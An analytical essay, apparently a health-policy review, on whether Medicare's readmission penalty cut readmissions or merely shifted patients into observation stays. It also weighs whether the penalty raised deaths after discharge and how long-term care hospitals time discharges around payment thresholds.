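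The 11% is probably too high for the patients the penalty covers. Zuckerman counted about 929,000 admissions a year for three of the four conditions, while Sheehy and colleagues counted 3.4 million in eleven months for all four. Lung disease, the fourth condition, could not account for the difference alone, so Sheehy's group probably includes patients who had one of these illnesses but were admitted mainly for something else. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, grouped patients by main diagnosis and found a much lower share for the three original conditions, rising from 2.3% before the HRRP to 4.4% after penalties began.

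Sabbatini and colleagues then measured how these stays affected the trend. They used a fifth of Medicare's hospital stays to calculate the 30-day return rate in two ways. One calculation followed CMS and counted only inpatient stays. The other also counted observation stays, both as first stays and as returns.

| 30-day return rate | Jan 2009–Mar 2010 | Oct 2012–Dec 2015 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
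| Original conditions, inpatient only | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Original conditions, with observation | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Other conditions, inpatient only | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Other conditions, with observation | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |

Counting observation stays as well as inpatient stays shrinks the fall for the original conditions by more than half. It also removes the evidence that the program worked better than no program. The original conditions improved by 0.35 points more than the others when only inpatient stays are counted, but by 0.10 points less when observation stays are included, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

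Part of that reversal comes from the comparison group. Among the other conditions, observation rose from 14.1% of first stays to 21.3%, and observation patients in that group come back less often than inpatients (about 14% against 19%). Seven more observation patients in every hundred lower the group's average return rate by nearly 0.4 percentage points even if nobody's risk changes. Including these patients is correct if they would previously have been inpatients, but it makes the comparison group look better than it was if emergency doctors would previously have sent them home. Sabbatini and colleagues partly tested for this by repeating the analysis with only the conditions for which observation was rare. The results were nearly identical, so the changing mix of patients is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

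### The jump at day 30 in hospitals without penalties

Albritton, Belnap and Savitz ran two regression discontinuity studies of heart failure patients to look for a change in the use of observation at day 30.

*The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) compares how often hospitals used observation for patients who returned just before and just after the cutoff. The researchers found no effect across all hospitals, but at hospitals that had not been penalized, the use of observation was 5.4% higher just before the cutoff.

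The scale of relabelling depends on whether the 5.4% is relative or in percentage points. Himmelstein and Woolhandler put observation at about a tenth of all hospital stays within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals relabelled about one returning patient in 185 if the 5.4% is relative to that tenth, or about one in 19 if it is in percentage points.

The team's 2017 study of length of stay covered 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals. Longer stays before the cutoff could mean that hospitals were placing sicker patients under observation instead of admitting them.

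| Hospitals | Extra hours just before the cutoff | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | −0.17 to 1.10 |
| Penalized | −0.19 | −1.24 to 0.86 |
| Not penalized | 1.00 | 0.14 to 1.85 |

Only the hospitals without penalties show an effect, and Albritton and colleagues report that it was no longer significant when they used a narrower band of days around the cutoff or a method that did not fit straight lines to the data. The two groups of hospitals also do not clearly differ from each other. The gap between them is about 1.2 hours, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 hours, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in eleven.

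It is also odd that hospitals without penalties would be the ones to respond, since those well below the threshold have nothing to gain. Albritton and colleagues expected the pattern anyway, because hospitals with low readmission rates may have a more thorough strategy for keeping them low. A hospital that reviews every returning patient would be more likely to notice that one has come back on day 29.

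Cause and effect could also run the other way, with relabelling keeping some hospitals out of the penalized group. Relabelling one returning patient in 185 would lower a hospital's excess readmission ratio by only about 0.006, enough to avoid a penalty if the hospital was already almost at the threshold. Relabelling one in 19 would lower the ratio by about 0.06, which could keep many more hospitals from being penalized. Chance is a third possible explanation, particularly for the result on length of stay.

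The null result across all hospitals limits how much relabelling could have depended on the date. Hospitals may still have relabelled patients regardless of the date, and researchers need other comparisons to explain the general growth.

### Audits, the two-midnight rule and medical change

Medicare pays private firms called recovery audit contractors to look for improper payments, and a main target was short inpatient stays that hospitals should have billed as observation. The government extended the audits nationwide in 2009, shortly before Congress created the HRRP. When auditors rejected an admission, the hospital could lose the entire payment. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) note in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* that the audits identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, while HRRP penalties came to $521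 million in fiscal 2022. The audits applied to every diagnosis, which fits the growth of observation among patients outside the program. Even Himmelstein and Woolhandler name the audits as the original cause of that growth and treat the readmission penalty as an added incentive.

In October 2013, CMS added the two-midnight rule, under which inpatient admission is generally inappropriate for stays that cross fewer than two midnights. This should have moved more short stays into observation, but Wright and colleagues found no change in the trend around that date.

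Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a commentary on their study, that most of the growth in observation stays was proper use under Medicare's own rules. Hospitals had learned to treat some patients in less than two midnights, and CMS had stopped requiring an inpatient stay for some procedures. On this view, the measure missed patients because care moved out of the category it counts, without any hospital trying to improve its score.

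Wright and colleagues tested the role of the penalty with a difference-in-differences analysis of more than seven million stays. Observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for the three original conditions, and from 4.2% to 5.8% for other conditions that hospitals mostly treat by admitting patients. After penalties began, the share grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the original conditions. They found no difference between penalized and other hospitals, and concluded that it was time to put the question "to rest".

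That conclusion goes a little too far, because the study's groups do not match the program's rules. The HRRP counts a return for any diagnosis, but the study sorted each stay by its own diagnosis. If a heart failure patient comes back with a kidney infection and the hospital relabels the return, the study does not count it among the original conditions. Some relabelling would therefore appear in the comparison group or drop out of the analysis.

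Their financial argument is also incomplete, because a hospital can choose which patients to relabel. Wright and colleagues reason that systematic relabelling would lose hospitals far more than it saved, since billing a stay as observation can cut the payment by more than 75%, while the average hospital penalty was $217,000 in 2018. This is true of a hospital that moves patients to observation indiscriminately. But at the hypothetical hospital that earns $8,000 for a heart failure stay, relabelling one returning patient would lose about $6,000 and save up to $40,000 in penalties, provided that the hospital ends up above the threshold.

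Audits don't give hospitals an overwhelming financial reason to choose observation either. If observation pays a quarter as much as admission, a hospital earns more from observation only when it expects auditors to reject more than three in four of the admissions concerned, leaving aside the cost of appeals. Audits can therefore best explain the shortest stays, where the risk of rejection was greatest. This lends some support to the objection that hospitals would not give up billions out of confusion. But audits expanded during the period and the two-midnight rule followed, so hospitals had reasons unrelated to readmissions to grow more cautious.

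The best evidence against the penalty as the main cause comes from hospitals that were exempt from it. Sabbatini and colleagues compared them with hospitals in the program and found that readmissions fell by 0.49 points more at the exempt ones. When they added observation stays, the gap was 0.50 points. Observation had therefore changed the trend by about the same amount in both groups, although only one of them could gain by avoiding the penalty. (The exempt hospitals include many small rural ones, so the groups are not closely matched.)

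The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, similarly concluded that the HRRP reduced readmissions without a material increase in observation stays or emergency visits (*Medicare Payment Advisory Commission Releases Report on Medicare*, 2018). Observation stays grew slightly faster after the program began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *MedPAC*, but the commission did not attribute the rise to the penalty.

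### How much of the fall relabelling can explain

Counting observation stays as readmissions removes 0.82 points of the 1.48-point fall in readmissions for the three original conditions, or 55%. A simpler calculation from Zuckerman's figures gives 57%, and Himmelstein and Woolhandler estimate 36% for all conditions. These figures assume that each additional observation stay replaced an admission. Some of the patients would otherwise have gone home from the emergency department, so about half is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate for the effect of observation stays alone. Emergency visits could add to that share, but nobody has shown how many of those patients hospitals would once have admitted.

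Almost all of the effect comes from returning patients, not first stays. Sabbatini and colleagues found a fall of 0.72 points when they kept only patients whose first stay was inpatient and counted their returns under observation. That is close to the 0.66-point fall they found when they included observation stays throughout.

The penalty itself accounts for a much smaller share. In that same group of patients, the return rate for the original conditions fell 0.31 points more than for the others when returns under observation counted, and 0.35 points more when they did not. Extra relabelling for penalized conditions made up the difference of about 0.04 points, or 3% of the 1.48-point fall. In Zuckerman's trends, observation rose 0.010 points a month faster for the original conditions than for the others after October 2012, which adds up to about 0.3 points by May 2015, or 9% of the 3.7-point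 fall. Both calculations would miss relabelling that the penalty led hospitals to adopt for every returning patient. That relabelling is unlikely to have been large, because observation was already rising at the same speed for both groups before Congress created the program.

The official readmission rate leaves out returning patients whom hospitals keep under observation, whether they do so for fear of an auditor or to avoid a penalty. When those patients are counted, the rate of returns to a hospital bed fell by about 0.7 percentage points, from a starting rate of more than 23%.

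## Did readmissions really fall, and did more patients die?

Readmissions fell after 2010, but the official figures overstate the drop because a longer claims form made patients look sicker on paper. Economists disagree about whether the penalty caused most of the fall or almost none of it. Over the same years, more heart failure and pneumonia patients died in the month after leaving hospital. That rise began before the program existed, and the evidence that the penalty caused it is weak.

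### A longer claims form

Recording more illnesses per patient raises a hospital's expected readmissions and so lowers its risk-adjusted rate. The model takes those illnesses mainly from each patient's Medicare claims for the previous twelve months. In simplified form:

risk-adjusted rate = average rate × (actual rate ÷ predicted rate)

Suppose 20% of patients return in each of two years, and the average rate is also 20%. In the first year the model predicts 20%, so the adjusted rate is 20%. In the second year the claims list more diagnoses and the model predicts 21%. The adjusted rate drops to 20% × 20/21, or about 19%, although the same share of patients came back.

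Ody, Msall and colleagues found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019) that this had happened across the country. Until the end of 2010, most hospitals filed claims in a format with room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth code for an external cause of injury. In January 2011, most switched, with CMS's encouragement, to a format with room for 25. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, so the added diagnoses probably belonged to patients whose claims would have run out of room in the old format.

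The researchers calculated the readmission rate for the three original conditions twice, once using every diagnosis on each claim and once using only the first nine. The two rates were almost identical until December 2010 and then diverged.

| Yearly change in risk-adjusted readmissions, in points | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007–March 2010 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010–September 2012 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
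| October 2012–November 2014 | −0.44 | −0.56 |

After Congress created the program, the fall in readmissions sped up by 1.04 points a year when all diagnoses are counted and by 0.54 points when only nine are. The form therefore accounts for 48% of the acceleration. The remaining 0.54 points a year adds up to 1.35 points over the thirty months before penalties began.

The longer form probably did little to lower penalties overall, because CMS compares hospitals with one another and nearly all of them switched. It did mislead people who compared rates across years. Ody and colleagues' series closely tracks those in earlier studies, so the longer form probably also accounts for part of the 3.7-point fall that Zuckerman reported.

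Raw rates avoid the problem because they aren't adjusted for patients' other diagnoses. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), the full analysis behind the commission's verdict on observation stays, compares raw rates in 2010 and 2016. Heart attack readmissions fell from 19.0% to 15.9% and heart failure readmissions from 23.6% to 21.4%. Pneumonia readmissions fell by 1.7 points, while the rate for conditions outside the program fell only from 16.3% to 15.6%. These figures may understate the improvement, since hospitals were admitting fewer mild cases by 2016 and the remaining patients were more likely to return. But the raw rates leave out patients who came back for observation. In MedPAC's risk-adjusted figures, counting those patients reduces the drop for covered conditions from 2.8 points to 1.7, close to the 1.5 points for other conditions.

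### How much of the fall the penalty caused

Readmissions could have fallen after 2010 for many reasons, so economists have looked for patients or hospitals that the penalty should have affected less.

Ody and colleagues used two such groups and noticed a problem with the usual comparison. Patients with the covered conditions had higher readmission rates to begin with. Suppose better drugs cut every readmission rate by a tenth. A rate of 20% falls by 2 points and a rate of 15% by 1.5, so a difference-in-differences calculation in percentage points wrongly attributes half a point of the drugs' effect to the program. Comparing percentage changes removes this error.

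In percentage points, the fall in readmission rates sped up by 0.22 points a year more for covered conditions than for other conditions at the same hospitals. In relative terms, the difference was about half a percent a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Ody and colleagues' second comparison group was patients with the same three conditions at critical access hospitals, which the HRRP exempts. They found no significant difference on either scale.

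The program may have had no effect, or it may have lowered readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies suggested. Better discharge routines for all patients could explain a drop everywhere, but not why exempt hospitals improved about as fast as covered ones. However, the estimate for exempt hospitals is imprecise because they had only 429,072 admissions, compared with 7 million at covered hospitals.

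In MedPAC's figures, the program looks less effective after risk adjustment. Between 2010 and 2016, raw readmissions fell by 13.2% for covered conditions and 4.5% for others. After risk adjustment, the declines were 14.9% and 13.0%. MedPAC concluded that the penalty caused some of the decline but that nobody could say how much.

Atul Gupta instead compared hospitals that were more exposed to the penalty with hospitals that were less exposed. He explains the method in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a post for a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Comparing penalized hospitals with the rest would have been misleading. Every hospital could receive a penalty, so even those that escaped one may have changed what they did. Some hospitals were also penalized only because of bad luck in the years that counted. Their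 readmission rates would have returned to normal anyway, and a researcher would have mistaken that drop for an effect of the penalty.

Gupta addressed the first problem by estimating each hospital's expected chance of a penalty and treating that probability as a dose, so a hospital with a 90% chance received a larger dose than one with a 10% chance. He addressed the second with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the dose but should affect the outcome in no other way. He used each hospital's readmission record from 2006–07, before Congress created the program. A hospital with high readmissions then was more likely to face a penalty later, but a temporary rise in readmissions in 2010 could not have influenced its earlier record.

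With this method, Gupta found that the penalty accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. About half of that effect came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Gupta measured quality of care using CMS scores for how often hospitals followed recommended practice, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival. These scores cover all patients, not only those in Medicare, so they measure changes in Medicare patients' care imprecisely.

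Ziedan and Kaestner repeated Gupta's analysis and got broadly similar estimates. For a hospital certain of a penalty, compared with one certain to avoid it, the two versions give these falls in readmissions:

| Condition | Gupta | Ziedan and Kaestner's repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Heart failure | 1.0 point | 2.3 points |
| Pneumonia | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |

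They then checked the assumption behind the estimates, that without the program, hospitals with high and low readmissions in 2006–07 would have changed by the same amount. If so, the two groups should have had the same trends before the penalty. Their trends were the same for pneumonia, but for heart attack and heart failure they differed up to three years before the penalty. Ziedan and Kaestner found a similar problem in simpler comparisons, where penalized and unpenalized hospitals were already diverging in 2008.

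They also considered the estimates too large to believe. In their replication, the penalty cut heart attack readmissions by 22%. One estimate they cite puts the preventable share of readmissions at about 27%, so hospitals would have had to prevent four out of five preventable readmissions. MedPAC puts that share at only 11%, which would make the result impossible. The objection is weaker against Gupta's account, which attributes half of the effect to admission decisions, because a hospital can decline to admit a returning patient even if the return was not preventable.

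### A bend at the penalty threshold

Ziedan and Kaestner's own method uses the payoff rule directly. Penalties began at an excess readmission ratio of 1, so if larger penalties lead to larger improvements, a graph of later readmissions against the earlier ratio should bend downward there. This is a regression kink design, and its basic equation is:

Y = a + b₁(r − 1) + b₂ × max(0, r − 1) + ε

Y is the hospital's later readmission rate and r is its ratio for 2009–11. The coefficient b₁ is the slope below the threshold, and b₂ is the change in slope above it. A negative b₂ would mean the penalty worked. Unlike Gupta's method, this one does not require hospitals with different records to follow the same trend.

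A hospital could incur a penalty for any of three conditions, so Ziedan and Kaestner studied them one at a time. For heart attack, for example, they kept only hospitals with ratios below 1 for heart failure and pneumonia. Across the three conditions, 234 hospitals had only a heart attack penalty, 362 had only a heart failure penalty and 315 had only a pneumonia penalty. Together, these were about 35% of all penalized hospitals.

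They found no significant bend for any condition in 2012, 2013 or 2014. The largest estimate, for heart failure in 2014, implies that an average penalty cut readmissions by about 0.9 percentage points, or 4%, but it was just short of statistical significance. They also tested higher and lower thresholds in case hospitals had responded at some other point, and none fitted the data better.

The method could still miss a real response. Under the penalty formula, one more readmission costs a hospital about the same whether its ratio is 1.02 or 1.20. Managers who weigh that cost would try equally hard to prevent readmissions at both ratios, and much less hard well below 1. On the graph, their effort would appear as a step down at the threshold instead of a bend. A regression that allows only a bend will treat the step as part of the overall slope, and it will find no bend at all if hospitals lie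 evenly on the two sides.

The results also seem to depend on how researchers set up the test. In an earlier paper with the same kind of design, Ziedan (2017) estimated that hospitals with heart attack penalties cut heart attack readmissions by 30% and raised spending on those patients by 40%.

There is separate evidence that hospitals tried to reduce readmissions. In *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, Gupta, David and Kim (2022) studied a home nursing firm. The firm gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, at least when those hospitals sent it more patients. The extra care did not appear to reduce readmissions.

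For pneumonia, Gupta's design passed the check on earlier trends and found a large effect, but the kink design found a small one that could be due to chance. For heart attack and heart failure, the large estimates depend on an assumption that data from earlier years contradict. The penalty may have reduced readmissions, but two-thirds looks like a high estimate of its share of the fall.

### More deaths after discharge

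Because the HRRP does not count deaths, a hospital that turned away someone who needed a bed could improve its score even if the patient died. The separate Medicare program that rewards low death rates offers limited protection. According to Gupta, it began to score deaths from the same conditions in 2013–14 and raises or lowers payments by at most about 1%, while the readmission penalty can reach 3%.

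A heart failure study led by Ankur Gupta (not Atul Gupta) raised concern that more patients were dying. It used a registry with 115,245 discharges from 416 hospitals. According to MedPAC, the risk-adjusted share of patients who died within a year rose from 31.3% before the program to 36.3% after it began. The raw share rose from 34.5% to 38.1%.

Deaths within 30 days also rose, but the increase was no longer significant once the researchers excluded patients in hospice, which cares for people near the end of life. Hospice use in the sample had doubled between 2010 and 2014. The increase in deaths within one year shrank but did not disappear. MedPAC found it hard to see why a penalty tied to 30 days would do more harm over a year than over a month. But excluding hospice patients could hide part of the penalty's effect. People in hospice seldom return to hospital, so the penalty might have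 encouraged doctors to refer patients to hospice.

In 2018 Wadhera and colleagues studied about 8 million hospital stays for the three original conditions between 2005 and 2015. They weighted the patients so that each period had a similar mix of recorded characteristics. Healthcare Economist's *Is the hospital readmissions reduction program bad for patients?* (2018) quotes their conclusion that the program was associated with more deaths in the 30 days after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attack. Most of the increase came from patients who died without being readmitted.

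Hospitals refusing patients who needed care would produce this pattern. One of the researchers suggested in Medical Xpress (2018) that the penalties may have pushed some doctors to turn such patients away, or drawn money and effort away from other improvements. But patients choosing to die at home or in hospice would also produce it, since they too die without returning to the hospital.

Both studies found that deaths rose after the policy. To show that the policy caused the increase, researchers would need to know how many patients would have died without it. Wadhera and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not establish this. Other researchers, often using the same Medicare records, reached more reassuring conclusions, mainly because they made different choices about which deaths to count, how to account for the earlier trend and the mix of patients, and which comparison group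 to use.

### Deaths before and after discharge

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined deaths in hospital and after discharge across 9.2 million stays between 2006 and 2014. The last column below, calculated from their rates, adds deaths in hospital to later deaths among patients who left alive.

| Condition | Died in hospital | Died within 30 days of discharge | Either |
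|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 10.4% → 9.7% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 17.0% → 16.0% |
| Heart failure | 4.3% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 11.4% → 12.4% |
| Pneumonia | 5.3% → 4.0% | 7.6% → 8.6% | 12.5% → 12.3% |

For pneumonia, deaths in hospital fell by more than deaths after discharge rose. For heart failure, the fall in hospital deaths offset a little under half of the rise after discharge. A study that starts at discharge counts only the later deaths, shown in the middle column.

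Some of these deaths may only have shifted from the hospital to the period after discharge. If a hospital sends a dying patient to hospice on Tuesday instead of keeping them until they die on Thursday, the death counts as occurring after discharge instead of in the hospital, but the patient's life is no shorter. Better hospital care can also increase deaths after discharge, because some patients who would once have died in the hospital now go home frail and at risk of dying there.

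Wadhera and colleagues also analyzed deaths within 45 days of admission, which include deaths in hospital. Penn LDI reports that they found no significant change in deaths among heart failure or pneumonia patients, and a fall among heart attack patients that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). So part of the disagreement disappears when researchers count deaths from the same starting point.

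### Trends that began before the program

Khera and colleagues estimated that before March 2010, death rates after discharge were already rising by 0.004 percentage points a month for heart failure and 0.005 for pneumonia, while the rate for heart attack was stable. They found no change in these slopes for any condition, either when Congress created the program or when penalties began, although the slope for readmissions turned clearly downward in 2010. Their work on the days after discharge found a smooth curve of deaths through day 30, which also suggests that the program did not increase deaths.

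At 0.004 points a month, the heart failure death rate would have risen by about 0.4 points over nine years, but it rose by 1.8, so the old trend may not have continued unchanged. If the yearly rates are unadjusted, part of the gap may come from the risk adjustment that Khera and colleagues applied to the monthly figures. The slope may also have steepened too gradually for the test to detect a change at either date.

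Wadhera and colleagues handled the earlier trend differently. They divided the years into two periods before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one afterward, and compared the changes from each period to the next. An invented example shows how the starting year can affect such a comparison. Suppose 7.4% of patients die after discharge every year from 2005 to 2007, and the rate then rises by 0.2 points every year, with no change of pace when the law passes in 2010. The averages are:

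- 7.4% for 2005–2007
- 7.8% for 2008–2010
- 8.4% for 2011–2013

The death rate rises by 0.4 points between the first two periods and by 0.6 between the last two, so the increase seems to speed up after the law. A researcher whose data began in 2008 would see a straight line.

The policy's start date is also debatable. CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates in 2009, Congress passed the law in March 2010, CMS announced the penalty formula in August 2011, and payments fell in October 2012. Ziedan and Kaestner object to using March 2010 because it assumes that hospitals reacted before they knew whether they would pay. That date is also defensible, since managers could see a penalty coming and many had their own published rates. But a slow rise in deaths will look like an effect of the policy with almost any of these dates as the start.

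### Sicker patients in hospital beds

Between 2010 and 2016, hospital admissions per person in traditional Medicare fell by 14% for heart failure, 11% for pneumonia and 8% for heart attack. MedPAC attributes this partly to better outpatient treatment and to the audits that discouraged short stays. If the patients no longer admitted were mostly mild cases, those still admitted were sicker on average.

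This alone could raise the death rate. Suppose 12 of 100 heart failure patients die, including one of the 14 with the mildest illness. If doctors begin to treat those 14 without admitting them, 11 of the 86 patients in hospital die. The rate rises from 12% to 12.8%, although every patient faces the same risk as before. That 0.8-point increase is nearly as large as the one-point rise for heart failure in the table above.

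MedPAC tried to remove this effect with its own risk adjustment, and counted deaths from admission until 30 days after discharge. Between 2010 and 2016, the raw death rate rose for heart failure but fell for heart attack and pneumonia. After risk adjustment, the rate fell for all three.

The longer claims form may also have lowered the adjusted death rate. If hospitals recorded more illnesses per patient, MedPAC's model would predict more deaths, and the adjusted rate would fall for the same reason that adjusted readmissions did. MedPAC responds that raw and adjusted readmission rates for heart attack stayed close together after 2010, which would not have happened if better record-keeping had driven the whole change. This is reassuring only if the new form affected heart attack patients as much as the others. Better support comes from measures that do not depend on the number of diagnoses.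 Heart failure patients in 2016 spent more time in intensive care and were less likely to go straight home without further care.

Ankur Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in the registry. The risk-adjusted rise in one-year deaths was larger than the raw rise (5.0 points against 3.6), which implies that the later patients looked slightly healthier on the measures in the registry. Recorded risk therefore appears to have risen in one data set and fallen in the other. Patients may also have differed in ways that neither data set recorded.

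### Hospitals compared with one another

In 2017 Dharmarajan and colleagues studied about 3,500 hospitals, with 3 million heart failure discharges, and found that hospitals that reduced readmissions more also tended to reduce deaths slightly more. If refusing readmissions killed patients, deaths should have risen most at those hospitals. The correlation for heart failure was only 0.066, and MedPAC got the same figure when it used later years and included deaths in hospital.

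The correlation explains less than half a percent of the differences between hospitals. Random variation, which is greatest at hospitals with few patients, pulls correlations toward zero. A hospital could also improve discharge care, which should lower both readmissions and deaths, while turning away some patients who needed a bed, which would lower readmissions and raise deaths. The correlation shows only the net result. Still, it is evidence against a large harm, especially because patients who die can't be readmitted, which would tend to push the two rates in opposite directions.

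Atul Gupta also used his comparison of hospitals at higher and lower risk of the penalty to study deaths. He counted deaths in hospital, which make up nearly half of all deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. He reported in Penn LDI, before the study was published, that the penalty reduced heart attack deaths by about 0.45 percentage points within 30 days and 1.3 points within a year. The first estimate was significant only at the 10% level and the second at the 5% level. He found no meaningful effect for heart failure or pneumonia.

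The published study also reports fewer heart attack deaths. But heart attack is one of the two conditions for which Ziedan and Kaestner found that readmission trends already differed between hospitals. They did not test deaths, so they did not refute the result, but it is hard to rely on as proof that the penalty saved lives.

Other evidence gives little sign that heart attack patients were harmed. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared deaths after discharge with a projection of the pre-HRRP trend. Among white heart attack patients, deaths during the penalty period matched the projection. Among Black patients, they were 1.5 points below it, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 3 points.

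Gupta suggests repeating Wadhera and colleagues' analysis at hospitals exempt from the penalty. If deaths rose just as much there, the HRRP was probably not responsible. MedPAC's data allow a rough version of this test that compares conditions instead of hospitals. The average raw death rate rose for conditions outside the program and fell for those inside it. Whatever was raising death rates among hospital patients was therefore not limited to the penalized conditions.

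### How many deaths refused readmissions could explain

The size of the fall in readmissions limits how many deaths hospitals could have caused by refusing to readmit patients. Raw heart failure readmissions fell by 2.2 per 100 discharges between 2010 and 2016. If Atul Gupta's estimates apply to heart failure, about a third of this fall, or 0.7 per 100, came from hospitals admitting fewer returning patients because of the penalty. Deaths after discharge rose by 1.8 per 100 between 2006 and 2014. Even if every refused patient had died as a result, these deaths would account for less than half of the rise.

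A smaller harm remains possible. If one in twenty of those refused patients died for lack of a bed, the death rate would rise by 0.035 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the other changes of the period in any of these studies. With about 440,000 heart failure stays a year in Khera and colleagues' data, that increase would mean roughly 150 more deaths a year.

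## Where are time thresholds exploited, and why there?

Agents exploit time thresholds where they set the date themselves. US long-term care hospitals choose the day a patient leaves, and the share of stays that end each day more than quadruples when a payment of about $13,500 falls due. One avoided readmission could save the hypothetical hospital about three times as much under the HRRP, yet hospitals barely delayed readmissions, so the size of the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

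### A payment that arrives on a set day

Long-term care hospitals treat patients who need weeks of hospital care after leaving an ordinary hospital. The category is more legal than medical, since a hospital qualifies if its patients stay at least 25 days on average. About 40 hospitals qualified in 1982, and more than 400 do now. Most are run for profit.

Medicare used to pay long-term care hospitals their estimated costs for each day. In October 2002 it began switching to a lump sum for each patient. Officials worried that hospitals would collect the lump sum and discharge the patient within days, so they set a minimum stay for the lump sum, equal to five-sixths of the previous year's average for the patient's diagnosis group. (The average is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long stays.) Medicare pays for shorter stays by the day.

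Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney calculated in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* that, for an average patient, the hospital received $1,380 for each day before the threshold, another $13,625 when the patient reached it, and nothing for any day afterward. The threshold averaged 22.6 days and ranged from 14 to 56 days depending on the diagnosis.

Long-term care hospitals have the opposite incentive from hospitals under the HRRP. A hospital that wants to avoid a readmission penalty gains if a bad event happens after the window closes. A long-term care hospital is rewarded once a patient's stay passes the threshold, so it gains by keeping a patient who is ready to go home, even though the rule was meant to stop hospitals from discharging patients too early.

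Einav and colleagues compared stays from 2000 to 2002, under the old daily payments, with stays from 2007 to 2012, under the new system. The share of stays ending each day jumped from about 2% to 9% at the threshold under the new system and stayed high for another seven to ten days, but there was no jump under the old one.

*Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) found the same response in records from fiscal 2004 to 2013. Hospitals discharged 25.7% of patients in the three days after the threshold and 6.8% in the three days before it. The spike in discharges moves with the threshold, which differs between diagnoses and changes from year to year, though some clustering might occur anyway because CMS derives the threshold from typical stays. Patients were also more likely to leave on the threshold day if their diagnosis carried a larger lump sum.

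The practice was more common at for-profit hospitals, those located inside ordinary hospitals, and those belonging to the two dominant chains, Kindred and Select. When one of these chains bought a competitor, the acquired hospital began to time more of its discharges, so the kind of patient the chains attract is unlikely to explain the difference. Eliason and colleagues also cite *Wall Street Journal* reporting that staff brought printouts of each patient's threshold date to meetings about treatment, and that bonuses depended partly on how many patients left near that date. Black patients were particularly likely to have their discharges timed.

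### How much longer patients stayed

In the earlier invented example, delay was worthwhile only within a few days of the cutoff, because each day of waiting cost the agent $200. Long-term care hospitals face almost no such cost before the threshold, since the daily payment roughly covers the daily expense. Einav and colleagues express the financial reason to keep a patient on day t as:

V × Pr(the patient reaches the threshold, given that they are still there on day t)

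V is the lump sum minus the expected cost of care after the threshold. Each day, a hospital has about a 2% chance of losing the patient for another reason, such as death or a relapse. Ten days before the threshold, the patient has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of reaching it, so the incentive is about 82% as strong as it is on the threshold day.

This explains why the researchers found a cluster of discharges after the cutoff but no sudden dip just before it. Hospitals had begun holding patients many days before the cutoff, so a test that looked for missing discharges only in the last few days would have found nothing. Eliason and colleagues estimate that the average hospital kept patients about a week longer than it would have if payment had not depended on length of stay.

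### Whether the longer stays harmed patients

Neither study found that timed discharge killed patients, though only Einav and colleagues tested this closely. About 30% of patients die within 90 days of entering a long-term care hospital, so a serious effect should be visible. The researchers followed patients wherever they went after discharge and found that the daily death rate, about 0.6%, did not change around the threshold. Their data rule out a rise of more than 0.05 percentage points.

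They also used the small yearly changes in the threshold. When it moved one day later, the average stay grew by 0.3 days. This let them rule out that one extra day in the hospital raises deaths within 90 days by more than 1.8%, or lowers them by more than 4.3%. These limits are tight for a single day, but if each day's effect adds up, seven extra days could still raise deaths by as much as 13%, or about four percentage points.

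Other harms are harder to measure. Longer stays expose patients to more hospital infections and medical errors, while patients discharged on the threshold day may still be too ill to leave. Einav and colleagues could not compare infection rates because hospitals record the infections patients catch there, but nobody keeps similar records for patients at home.

The finding on deaths fits what happened when some of these hospitals closed. *Patient Outcomes After Long-Term Acute Care Hospital Closures* studied ordinary hospitals that lost the facility where they had been sending patients with a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck. After the closures, transfers and spending fell and mortality did not change significantly, though do-not-resuscitate orders became more common.

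In 2023 Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney argued in another paper that long-term care hospitals are largely wasteful. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Commissioned Report Challenges Inappropriate Conclusions Regarding Long Term Care Hospitals* (2025) objects that the paper used data more than ten years old and relied on weak assumptions about whether nursing facilities can replace this care. The age of the data is also a fair complaint about the study of discharge timing, whose data end in 2012, but it does not cast doubt on the spike the researchers found in those years.

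The American Hospital Association's *Long-term Care Hospital Reform Principles* (2026) asks the government to lower the 25-day average stay that a hospital must maintain to qualify. The requirement dates from 1983, and stays at ordinary hospitals have become 30% shorter since then. The association says a lower figure would allow some patients to leave earlier. Nursing homes make a similar argument about Medicare's three-day rule for nursing-facility coverage. AHCA/NCAL's *Study Finds Medicare Three-Day Stay Requirement ‘Suboptimal’ for Skilled Nursing Patients* cites research in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found longer hospital stays and no improvement in patients' health. Both groups would benefit from looser rules, but their complaints match the pattern at the payment threshold.

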